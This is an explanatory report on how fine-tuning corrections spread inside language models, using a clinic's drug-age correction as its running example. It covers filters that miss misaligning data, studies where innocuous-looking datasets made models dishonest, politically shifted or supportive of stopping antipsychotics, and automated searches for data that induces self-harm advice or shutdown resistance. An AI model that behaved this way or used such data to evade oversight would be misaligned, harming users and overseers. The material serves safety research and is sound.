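*Knowingly Wrong* tested several ways to detect the danger before training. The researchers ran two content filters over 400 answers from each dataset for seven of the facts. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false dataset, and GPT-4o, used as a judge of harm, flagged at most 1.25%. Both flagged most of the openly harmful advice included for comparison.

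| Training data | Llama Guard flagged | GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate for any false fact | 2.25% | 1.25% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |

Llama Guard seems to have flagged answers partly because they were about medicine. A clinic that relied on it might have to review many sound medical answers and still miss a file that misaligns its chatbot.

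A simple classifier that counted words told the two false versions apart 89% of the time. But when the researchers trained it on six facts and tested it on the seventh, its accuracy fell to 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It had learned wording specific to each fact, which would not help it judge a new file.

The researchers also tried persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. Both false versions scored higher than the true one on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the method could detect the falsehood. But it couldn't predict how much harm the falsehood would do, because the two false versions had about the same average score even though one did more harm.

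A check after training is more promising. If the corrected chatbot writes that pitolisant is for patients aged 6 and over but still gives "18" the higher probability on a multiple-choice question, it has the kind of inconsistency that accompanied misalignment in these experiments. The researchers likewise recommend testing both whether a model can state an update and whether it believes it.

### Would a true correction do the same?

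Every damaging claim in *Knowingly Wrong* was false, while an operator's correction should be true. The researchers argue that this difference doesn't protect the model, because it can compare a training example only with what it has already learned.

The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that true updates cause the same harm. In the experiments, the models that accepted the new claim most fully were the least misaligned, and a model may accept a true correction more fully than a false account of a famous vote.

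The facts that the researchers left out would make a good test of whether disbelief causes the harm. They began with 20 facts and dropped eight, all about events after the original model's training cutoff, because the model didn't hold the true version. For some of these, a model may firmly believe the outdated version. The researchers could train one copy on the true new fact and another on the outdated one it already believes. If disbelief causes the harm, the copy trained on the true fact should become more misaligned. If the copy trained on the outdated fact becomes more misaligned instead, falsehood itself must matter in some way that the current explanation leaves out.

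Such a test should also cover other training methods and models. The experiments used only LoRA on questions and answers, with Qwen and Gemma models that don't reason before they answer. Synthetic document fine-tuning might do less harm, because it also surrounds a claim with a coherent account and often replaces the old belief. But the model in *Knowingly Wrong* was trained on the coherent stories as questions and answers, so the results can't show that training on documents is safe.

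### Accurate data that changes a model's outlook

Training data can change a model's character without contradicting anything it believes. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, from December 2025, Betley and other researchers trained a model on outdated names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as though it were living in an earlier century. The names had once been correct, but together they suggested that period. A clinic that trains a model on many old drug rules without their dates might run a similar risk, which is another reason to present old rules as history.

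Data that a business might use can have similar effects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers. One set gave defensible free-market answers to questions about economics, and another answered the same questions from the left. Neither mentioned parties or politicians. A judge model rated the trained models' answers on other subjects from 0 to 1 for political leaning. Training on the free-market answers moved the average rating 0.19 to the right, and training on the left-leaning answers moved it 0.17 to the left. The answers shifted on criminal justice and even on food and holidays.

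More practical training material shifted the models almost as much. Sixty-two answers about pricing, investment and similar business questions produced about three-quarters of the rightward shift, and 50 answers about workplace policy produced 90% of the leftward shift. The models trained on economics even changed their choices between literal directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The original model chose the "right" option, which included clockwise and starboard, 47% of the time, compared with 54% after free-market training and 42% after left-wing training.

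The medical results matter more to a clinic. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 accurate answers about food safety in the style of a wellness magazine, and 50 advertisements for food supplements in which every claim had research support. They tested how firmly the models challenged users who described dangerous delusions, again on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.74 for the original model to 0.58 after training on the food-safety answers and 0.59 after training on the advertisements. The model trained on the advertisements approved of a user's decision to stop taking antipsychotic drugs. A correction file should therefore use the plain tone of a drug label, because the model may learn the tone along with the facts.

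Some of these effects are small. On Google's Gemma-3 12B, the economics answers moved the average by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. GPT-4.1 also moved only slightly in the expected directions on an outside survey of political opinions. Nearly all the models did as well at arithmetic as before, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the changes.

Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data helped one model more than the other. The model trained on left-leaning economics kept about half its shift, which remained significant in all ten subject areas tested, while the one trained on right-leaning economics kept a significant shift in only two.

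Graham and colleagues also found a way to get some warning of these changes using little compute. They put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt and asked it the test questions. Its answers usually shifted in the same direction as the fine-tuned model's, but less. On some subjects, however, the examples in the prompt had almost no effect, while fine-tuning caused a large shift.

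## Why side effects are hard to predict

Graham and colleagues predicted some side effects by putting a few training examples in the prompt, but they missed some of the largest. Predicting side effects more accurately is hard because a model uses the same weights for many subjects, a corrected fact doesn't determine what else should change, and a training file can fit more than one explanation of why its answers differ from what the model learned before.

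### How one training step changes other answers

A short calculation links a training step on one question to the model's answer to any other. Let *p*(target) be the probability of the corrected answer, and let *g*(target) be the gradient of its logarithm, a list with one number for each weight. One training step changes the weights by

*η* · *g*(target),

where *η* is the learning rate. A small change in the weights alters the log-probability of any other answer by roughly the inner product of that change with the other answer's gradient. (To find an inner product, multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results.) Therefore

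change in log *p*(other) ≈ *η* · *g*(other) · *g*(target).

The meaning of the questions matters only through its effect on the gradients. If the two answers depend on entirely different weights, the product of their gradients is zero. If they depend on the same weights in the same direction, training on one also makes the other more probable.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) applies this kind of analysis to language models. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), illustrates it with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. After one training step on a picture of a 4, the network gave "4" a higher probability for a picture of a 9, which looks similar, but its output for a picture of a 0 hardly changed.

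A model with only two weights shows how this can spoil a correction. Suppose it represents each question by two features, multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. It answers "6" if the sum is positive and "18" if it is negative. The weights start at −3 and −2, and training on the target question raises the first weight by 6.

| Question | Features | Right answer | Score before | Change | Score after |
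|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: minimum age for pitolisant | (1, 0) | 6 | −3 | +6 | +3 |
| Same question, reworded | (0.9, 0.1) | 6 | −2.9 | +5.4 | +2.5 |
| Neighbour: minimum age for an adults-only narcolepsy drug | (0.6, 0.8) | 18 | −3.4 | +3.6 | +0.2 |
| Unrelated: US voting age | (0, 1) | 18 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

In this model the gradient of a score is the question's features, so the other questions' inner products with the target are 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The correction carries over to the reworded question, but the model now also gives 6 as the minimum age for the adults-only drug, even though its original answer to that question had been the most confident of the four.

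Adding the neighbour to the training file would fix that answer. To keep its score at −3.4 while the first weight is 3, training has to move the second weight from −2 to −6.5. But this also changes the score for the voting age, which the first correction had not changed. Here the model only becomes more certain of a right answer, but it could now answer another question incorrectly if that answer depended on the old value of the second weight.

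### Why the rule does not give a forecast

The rule compares one pair of answers at a time, and users might ask any number of questions. A computer can check thousands of pairs, but the operator has to think of the questions first. A clinic might check its chatbot's answers about every narcolepsy drug and never think to check whether it still challenges a patient's delusions. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) makes the problem manageable by limiting its predictions to a fixed collection of earlier examples. It predicts which of these a model will get wrong after someone corrects a particular error.

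The gradients also change during training, because they depend on the weights. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that the overlap between examples' gradients stays nearly constant in very wide networks trained with small steps. It adds that Ren and Sutherland found a weaker kind of stability when fine-tuning language models, in which the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly the same. An operator may therefore be able to rank questions by risk without knowing how much any answer will change.

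A side effect can reverse direction during training. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 examples and tracked the probability of alternative answers to 500 of the training questions. Paraphrases of a trained answer became more probable at first and then less probable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* attributes this to two opposing effects. Training raises a paraphrase's probability because the paraphrase resembles the trained answer, but also lowers it because the trained answer becomes more probable and all the probabilities must add up to one. As the model learns the trained answer, the first effect weakens and the second outweighs it. A forecast based on the first step would miss the later fall.

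The trained answer to one question also kept becoming more probable as a reply to other questions in the file, where it made no sense. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as a possible reason why fine-tuning strengthens some hallucinations. A correction file in which most answers are "6 years" might be especially prone to this effect.

Finally, the rule is accurate only for small steps. Its error on each step grows roughly with the square of the learning rate, so a rate 20 times as high makes the error about 400 times as large. The rule also assumes plain gradient steps, but most fine-tuning programs rescale each step using earlier ones.

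*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well gradients predict side effects in practice. The researchers used direct editing to change facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, for example by making Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen. They then asked the models about facts that should change as a result, such as the language he speaks. The more similar the gradients of the two facts were before the edit, the more often the second fact changed correctly, with a correlation as high as 0.85.

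Similar gradients also explained some odd mistakes. Models edited to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", because the statement and its negation had very similar gradients. When asked about his language, they sometimes answered "Syria" instead of "Arabic".

However, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in the model's answers about facts that should have stayed the same. Their measure helps predict where a correction will spread as intended, but not the unintended changes that an operator worried about damage needs to anticipate.

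### What a corrected fact leaves open

Even with better calculations, the operator could not tell which changes are mistakes. In the two-weight model, the target question determines the first weight but not the second. With the second weight at −2, the model gives 6 as the minimum age for both drugs. At −6.5, it gives 6 only for pitolisant. Both settings fit the corrected fact equally well, so which one training produces depends on the starting weights and what else is in the file.

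Changing one fact can require further changes, which researchers call ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) gives the example of moving the footballer Lionel Messi to a new team, which might also change his league and the country he lives in. Moving Rome from Italy to France would affect many more facts, including the location of the Colosseum. Changes to well-known subjects generally have more consequences. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models do worse on questions that are more logical steps away from the changed fact.

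*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) points out that close links between facts can help a change spread to related facts that should also change, but can cause conflict when the linked facts need to change in different ways. The age limits of pitolisant and other narcolepsy drugs are probably an example of this.

For many facts, nobody can list the right consequences. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, trace this to belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational person should change their beliefs in response to new information. Someone who learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots can't tell from that fact alone whether both are American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. Other consequences are a matter of degree. Learning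 that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much.

The right response to a correction also depends on a model's other beliefs, so two models could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same correction. Learning that the FDA approves pitolisant from age 6 might make it seem more likely that regulators elsewhere have done the same, or that an insurer will pay for a child's treatment. The operator can look up whether these things are true, but can't derive them from the correction. A bare question-answer pair also omits the source and the reason for the change, which a person would use to decide how far to revise other beliefs.

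Hase and colleagues also doubt that a few training steps amount to belief revision. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a fixed body of text, so it never has to update its beliefs as the world changes.

To test this, they needed a world in which every consequence had an exact answer. They built one from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and added links such as one between a person's university and their likely occupation. They trained a small model with 83 million weights on 204 million tokens of statements about this world. A separate statistical model calculated what a perfectly rational reader of the same text would conclude:

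*P*(occupation) = Σ *P*(occupation | university) · *P*(university),

where the sum covers every university the person might have attended. In one case, a change of university made "politician" the most likely occupation instead of "Hollywood producer".

After fine-tuning with LoRA, the language model gave the changed fact, such as a person's new university, every time. When a second fact about the same person should have changed too, it gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. Facts about other people were almost unaffected. The correction had spread too little, the opposite of the error in the two-weight example. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, and theirs hadn't properly learned what words such as "and" and "not" meant.

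### How implanted facts affect nearby beliefs

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* looks for the same kind of spread inside larger models. It used synthetic document fine-tuning to implant three absurd claims in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. A truthfulness probe then gave a score from 0 to 1 to each claim and to 20 statements that would be more likely if the claim were true. For example, if astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula. The table shows how much the scores changed.

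| Implanted claim | Claim, 3B | Consequences, 3B | Claim, 8B | Consequences, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cake-baking instructions, such as using frozen butter | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematical results depend on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The smaller model rated the consequences as more believable in all three cases, but the larger one did so in only one. The smaller model's scores also changed for unrelated statements, which should not have been affected, while the larger model's scores for them stayed mostly stable. A trial run on a small model could therefore mislead an operator about what will happen in a larger one.

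Strong prior beliefs were no more stable than weak ones. Among the related statements, scores near 0 tended to rise the most and scores near 1 tended to fall the most. Part of this is unavoidable, since a score near 0 has little room to fall, but the unrelated statements showed no such trend.

The models also became worse at separating plain truths from plain falsehoods. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the average scores for true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left the gap almost unchanged. But training on mathematics problems narrowed it to 0.75, so false content may not be the only cause. The experiment was small, and a probe measures what a model represents rather than what it tells a user.

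### Two explanations for the same answers

Suppose a model has learned that the minimum age for pitolisant is 18, and then trains on the answer "6". It can learn that the minimum age is 6, or that it is now writing as someone who gets facts wrong. Either change lowers the loss by making "6" more probable. The first should affect a few answers about pitolisant, while the second could affect answers on any subject.

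Hase and colleagues suggest that because a language model learns from the writing of many people, it may simulate speakers with different beliefs instead of having one set of its own. A correction might then change only one simulated speaker's beliefs.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the rest of the file could matter. Suppose the odds that any one fact has changed are 1 in 100, and the odds that a text comes from an unreliable speaker are 1 in 10,000. After one surprising answer, a changed fact is the better explanation by 100 to 1. After three surprising answers on unrelated subjects, that explanation requires three separate changes, with odds of 1 in a million, so an unreliable speaker becomes the better explanation by 100 to 1.

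This calculation ignores how well each explanation predicts the particular answers, and training doesn't carry it out. But it gives another reason to date and explain each correction, which makes the change more plausible, and to mix in familiar facts that an unreliable speaker would probably get wrong. It also fits the result in *Knowingly Wrong* that a coherent false story usually did less harm than answers written to be wrong.

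Some evidence suggests that the effects of training on a speaker's opinions spread further than the effects of training on descriptions of the world. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on conversations expressing liberal or conservative views changed their behaviour even on a test of gender bias, although the effect weakened on less closely related questions. Training on synthetic documents describing factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the models' attitudes only on directly related questions. However, the two kinds of training also covered different subjects, which could account for some of the difference.

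### Predicting where a new fact will leak

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, had more success with the narrower question of when a word from a new text will appear where it doesn't belong. They call this effect priming. After training on a text that linked the colour vermilion with joy, a model also used "vermilion" for human skin, sand and polluted water.

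The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write most of their 1,320 texts. There were 110 for each of 12 keywords, which named colours, places, jobs and foods. The texts ranged from plain facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to scrambled words. For each text, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which they inserted it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data. They then gave the model openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and calculated

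priming = average of [*P*(keyword) after training / *P*(keyword) before training].

The researchers compared eight measurements available before training, including the text's length and how hard it was to read. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword at the point where it appeared in the new text. When that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, training usually caused priming, and when it was higher, training caused very little. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It also held among the 110 texts for each keyword, which shared the same test openings, so it wasn't just a result of some keywords being rarer than others.

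Training on a text three times was enough to produce the pattern, even with 20 batches between repetitions. Priming was much weaker when the openings were about a different theme, such as countries instead of colours. Putting the text in the prompt instead of training on it also greatly weakened the link between a keyword's probability and priming.

The gradient rule doesn't fully explain the threshold. The size of one training step depends partly on 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the trained token. This is 0.999 for a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 0.99999 for 1 in 100,000, so the first step should be almost the same size. The difference must come from the gradients themselves or build up over later steps. Sun and colleagues say the mechanism is still unknown. A more surprising text may require a larger total change, and in PaLM 2 priming did increase along with memorization over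 the first five steps, but in Llama and Gemma it didn't.

They nevertheless found two ways to reduce priming. The first was to rewrite a text so that explanations and closely related words came before the keyword, which made the keyword less surprising. On 48 of the texts that had caused the most priming, this cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and PaLM 2 still learned the original text. Ordinary paraphrasing and adding logical consequences helped less. This is good evidence that a low keyword probability helps cause priming, though the rewriting also made the texts longer.

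The second method discarded the largest 8% of the weight changes after training. Sun and colleagues discovered it by accident while testing the opposite approach. In PaLM 2, it cut the median priming score by 96%, while the model still retained the new text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. It also worked in Gemma and Llama. The method requires access to the weights.

An operator with an open model can use the first method before training on the pitolisant correction. If the model gives "6" a probability below 1 in 1,000 in the corrected sentence, the operator could revise the text to mention children with narcolepsy and the FDA's decision to extend the approval before the number appears. The threshold is only a rough guide here, because it comes from older models and from nouns rather than numbers. A high priming score can also be harmless, since a word that becomes 100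 times as likely may still almost never appear.

### Predicting broader changes in behaviour

Predicting a change in a model's character is harder, and such changes can surprise even the developers of the most advanced models. After releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that training data meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and lists several competing theories of such effects. Some researchers attribute them to a change in the character the model adopts, some to ordinary learning from the data, and others to the geometry of the model's internal representations. Each theory implies a way of predicting side effects, but researchers had only dozens of known examples on which to test the theories.

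To find more examples, the researchers automated the search for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking requests and replies that would cause a chosen behaviour, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown, that AI auditors would not expect. The search produced 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours. It used a model with only 1.7 billion weights, but many of the datasets had the same effect on other models.

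Ye and colleagues then tested people and an advanced AI model on 64 of the datasets. When asked to predict a behaviour that a dataset caused, machine learning researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AI model was right 86% of the time, though larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones. The search had favoured datasets with hidden effects, so people may do better on ordinary datasets, but an operator can't tell whether a dataset is ordinary by reading it.

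The benchmark in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. On a set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as guessing. Models did worse than chance when predicting changes in their own behaviour. This task may be harder than the one set by Ye and colleagues because the forecaster has to decide whether an effect will appear at all.

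Chen and colleagues did better by having an AI auditor examine the dataset and then combining four numbers:

logit *P*(increase) = *c* + *w*₁ · base rate + *w*₂ · coherence + *w*₃ · breadth + *w*₄ · prior tendency.

The base rate is how often a given misbehaviour emerged in earlier training runs. Coherence is how consistently the data encourages that misbehaviour, and breadth is how strongly the data encourages misbehaviour of any kind. Prior tendency is how often the model already misbehaves in that way. The constants come from earlier runs on weaker models.

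This method was right 69.7% of the time on stronger models and datasets that it hadn't trained on. It relied almost entirely on breadth, which fits the idea that a model learns a general character from the data as well as particular answers. But the forecasts are too unreliable to use for approving a training file. Only about 22% of the cases in the main test set involved a real increase. If the method is equally accurate on cases with and without an increase, then for every 100 cases it would give about 39 warnings, 15 of them correct, and miss seven real increases.

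Other methods can correctly predict the direction of a side effect but badly misjudge its size. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes one that estimates hidden changes without training the model. In a test involving pandas, it predicted that Qwen2.5-32B would show the behaviour 23.2% of the time, but the rate after training was 63.4%. Screening the data by keywords or by meaning had predicted no risk. In the same test with the smaller Qwen3-14B, the forecast took about seven minutes on one GPU, while training took 42. An operator with a small correction file can therefore often train a trial copy and test that instead.

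## Whether editing the weights directly does better

Direct editing is meant to change only the weights that produce the model's answer about pitolisant's minimum age. So far it has worked best for single facts in small open models, and well-run fine-tuning has matched or beaten it on long lists of corrections. If direct editing worked reliably, notices, retrieval and fine-tuning would be workarounds.

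### How ROME edits a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the layers that matter for recalling a fact, using causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model answers "Seattle" and they save its internal states. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved state. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that state carries information about the fact. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect, mainly through the feed-forward layers.

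ROME then treats one of these layers as a store of key-value pairs. The key is a vector that the layer computes from the subject's name, and the value is the vector it returns, which encodes information about the subject. To correct the age given for pitolisant, ROME averages the drug's key *k* over several short texts. It finds a new value *v* by adjusting the layer's output until the model outputs "6", with a penalty for changing the model's general description of pitolisant.

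The last step is to change the layer's weights *W* so that *k* returns *v* exactly, while the values for all other keys change as little as possible. The solution is

*W*(new) = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*),

where *C* summarizes the directions that keys usually take, estimated from Wikipedia text. Another drug's value still changes if its key overlaps with pitolisant's. In the two-weight model from the previous section, a version of ROME without *C* would raise the first weight by 6, just as training did, and the adults-only drug would again get the wrong age.

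ROME nevertheless did well in its first tests. After Meng and colleagues edited false facts into GPT-2 XL, the model ranked the new answer above the original on 96% of reworded prompts. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, it ranked the right answer higher 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer scored 88% on the reworded prompts but only 40% on the neighbouring subjects. But ROME edits only one fact at a time, and each edit works in only one direction, as with the reversal curse.

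### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, edits many facts at once. It spreads the change over several layers and minimizes the total error on new and old facts. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, gave the new answer to 97% of the questions, and to 90% when the researchers reworded them. After 10,000 ROME edits made one after another, it gave the new answer to only 21%.

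Corrections usually arrive over months, however, so an operator has to edit the same model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that repeated edits with ROME or MEMIT increasingly disturbed other facts. They also erased earlier edits, though MEMIT erased only about a third as many as ROME.

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by allowing only weight changes that leave the layer's output almost unchanged for the keys of about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. In the two-weight model, protecting the adults-only drug leaves one permitted direction. Correcting pitolisant then means changing the weights by +6 and −4.5, the same result as adding the neighbour to the training file. The voting-age score still changes because it isn't protected. Protecting it too would leave no permitted direction, making the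 correction impossible. A real layer has thousands of dimensions and far more room for edits, but every protected fact can still restrict later ones.

After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer in 99% of cases, compared with 66% for MEMIT, but its accuracy on neighbouring subjects still fell from 89% to 68%. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers only the facts sampled from Wikipedia, so a clinic can't assume that it covers the minimum age for every narcolepsy drug.

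Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these results at 2,000 edits. But at 5,000 edits, all four models they tested gave the new answer the higher probability only 48–49% of the time. Guessing would score about the same, because the test compares only two answers. Two of the models scored higher again at 10,000 edits, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the recovery was real.

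AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, two other small open models. Gemma-2 rescales the output of the edited layer, which may break the method's assumption that the change passes through unaltered. Even at 2,000 edits, models that passed the probability tests wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the editing or a bug in the published code caused this.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

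The case for direct editing assumes that locating where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well a ROME edit to that layer worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Edits to the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally change still worked for many facts that causal tracing placed in other layers.

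Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override information the model gathers in other layers. Causal tracing may therefore correctly show where information about a fact appears without helping much in choosing where to edit. They tested short English prompts on models with at most 6 billion weights, and warn that results may differ for larger models.

Later work on fine-tuning also found no single right place to make an edit. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, trained one part of one layer at a time in three models. Almost every location gave near-perfect success on the trained questions, but the location affected performance on reworded questions and general tests. Training several layers or the whole model harmed general abilities more. Limiting a change to a small part of the network can therefore be useful even if that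 part isn't where the fact is "stored".

### Realistic tests

Many early scores for weight editing came from tests that helped the edited model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, applied six editing methods to questions that models had answered wrongly, correcting one fact at a time. The average success rate in Llama 2 7B was 38.5%, compared with about 96% reported in earlier studies.

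Two testing practices explain most of the gap. The first is teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it writes, so an early mistake can't cause later ones. The second is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. One edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then kept repeating his name. An older test would have accepted that answer, just as it would accept "6" from a chatbot that then added "but only in adults".

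The 38.5% average slightly understates how well ROME works, because it includes a method that scored 1%. On Llama 3 8B, single edits succeeded 69% of the time with ROME, 65% with MEMIT and 56% with fine-tuning, and side effects were small. A clinic with one correction to make and a suitable open model could reasonably try ROME. But after 1,000 edits in a row, ROME and MEMIT succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in any of the three models. Fine-tuning still succeeded 23–53% of the time, but it preserved at most 20% of the unrelated knowledge tested.

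That fine-tuning was also poorly set up, according to *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, which shares several researchers with the earlier study. Editing studies usually trained a model on one correction until the model had memorized it, then moved on to the next, so later corrections overwrote earlier ones. Going through the whole list repeatedly, as ordinary fine-tuning does, raised one method's success rate on 1,000 corrections to Llama 3 8B from 75% to 99.7%. Training on several corrections at each step also reduced the damage to the model's general abilities.

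The researchers combined these changes with training only a small part of the network, and compared the result with direct editing on 3,000 corrections. The models wrote complete answers without help. The table gives percentages, and general ability is the average over five tests.

| Model and method | Trained questions | Reworded questions | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before correction | – | – | 57.3 |
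| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, localized fine-tuning | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before correction | – | – | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 39.6 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | 2.7 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, localized fine-tuning | 98.9 | 74.4 | 59.1 |

MEMIT did better than fine-tuning on another set of facts, where the test prompts began with irrelevant text, scoring 48% against 33% on Llama 3 8B. Adding similar text to the fine-tuning data removed that advantage. Fine-tuning also worked at a much larger scale. After 100,000 corrections, Qwen2.5-72B answered 99.8% of the trained questions and 57.6% of the reworded ones, and its general ability fell by only about two points. But adding a correction means training again on the full list. These tests also left out implication questions, so they don't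 show how well a model would use a new guideline in a treatment plan.

### The comparison in 2026

Newer methods try to suppress the old answer as well as teach the new one. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, found that ordinary fine-tuning can leave the old answer with a high probability. Their method, CoRSA, trains a LoRA adapter to increase

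margin = log *p*(new answer) − log *p*(old answer).

It also favours weights for which small later changes barely raise the loss, so that further updates are less likely to undo the correction. The researchers compared it with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, MEMIT and F-Learning, which makes the model forget the old answer before teaching it the new one. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B after a set of edits that replaced true facts with false ones.

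| Result (%) | LoRA | MEMIT | F-Learning | CoRSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions answered with the new fact | 25.3 | 27.0 | 28.7 | 39.7 |
| Reworded questions answered with the old fact | 9.8 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| MMLU score (71.7 before) | 70.5 | 55.1 | 58.3 | 70.8 |
| Forgetting of these facts after a second set of updates | 20.7 | 34.2 | 25.4 | 14.1 |

All four methods scored 97–98% on the prompts used for the updates, so a test that repeated those prompts would not have shown the differences between them. MEMIT did slightly better than ordinary LoRA on reworded questions, but lowered the model's MMLU score by more than 15 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA did slightly better than MEMIT on the reworded questions, and again did much less damage. The comparison did not include AlphaEdit or the localized fine-tuning method.

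Some old answers also came back after the second set of updates, which concerned other facts. In Qwen3-4B, this happened in 17% of cases with LoRA, 13% with MEMIT and 8% with CoRSA. A clinic should therefore repeat its pitolisant questions after each new correction. If it uses CoRSA, it should also include questions to which "18" is the right answer, because the model might otherwise learn to avoid that number.

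Direct editing is also limited because it takes each fact as a subject, a relation and an answer. "Pitolisant, minimum age, 6" fits that form, but the full correction also gives a country, two conditions, a date and perhaps a dose. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't apply MEMIT to changes in programming libraries for a similar reason. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit did poorly compared with synthetic document fine-tuning, which suggests that changing one association seldom changes the beliefs that follow from it.

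### Reading a belief and rewriting it

Looking inside a model can help with a correction even if it doesn't show which weights to change. A truthfulness probe can reveal that a fine-tuned chatbot still represents "pitolisant is only for adults" as true. In *Knowingly Wrong*, this kind of surviving belief was associated with wider misalignment. The operator could then add more varied documents or reject the trained copy. A probe can be wrong, so its result should only supplement the test questions.

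Steering goes further by changing the activations as the model writes. Chen and colleagues, who studied false premises that models leave uncorrected, recorded a model's activations when it corrected a claim and when it went along with the same claim in a task. They averaged the difference and added it to the activations at a middle layer. In a smaller test on Qwen3.5-9B, this made the model correct 50% of the claims, compared with 10% when they added a random vector.

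The strongest version of steering damaged the model's reasoning, but a gentler method did not. This method uses the model's attention to locate the false claim, then strengthens the claim's representation at the last layer. With it, Qwen corrected 33% of the false claims it had previously failed to correct, and its score on a test of 233 reasoning questions did not drop.

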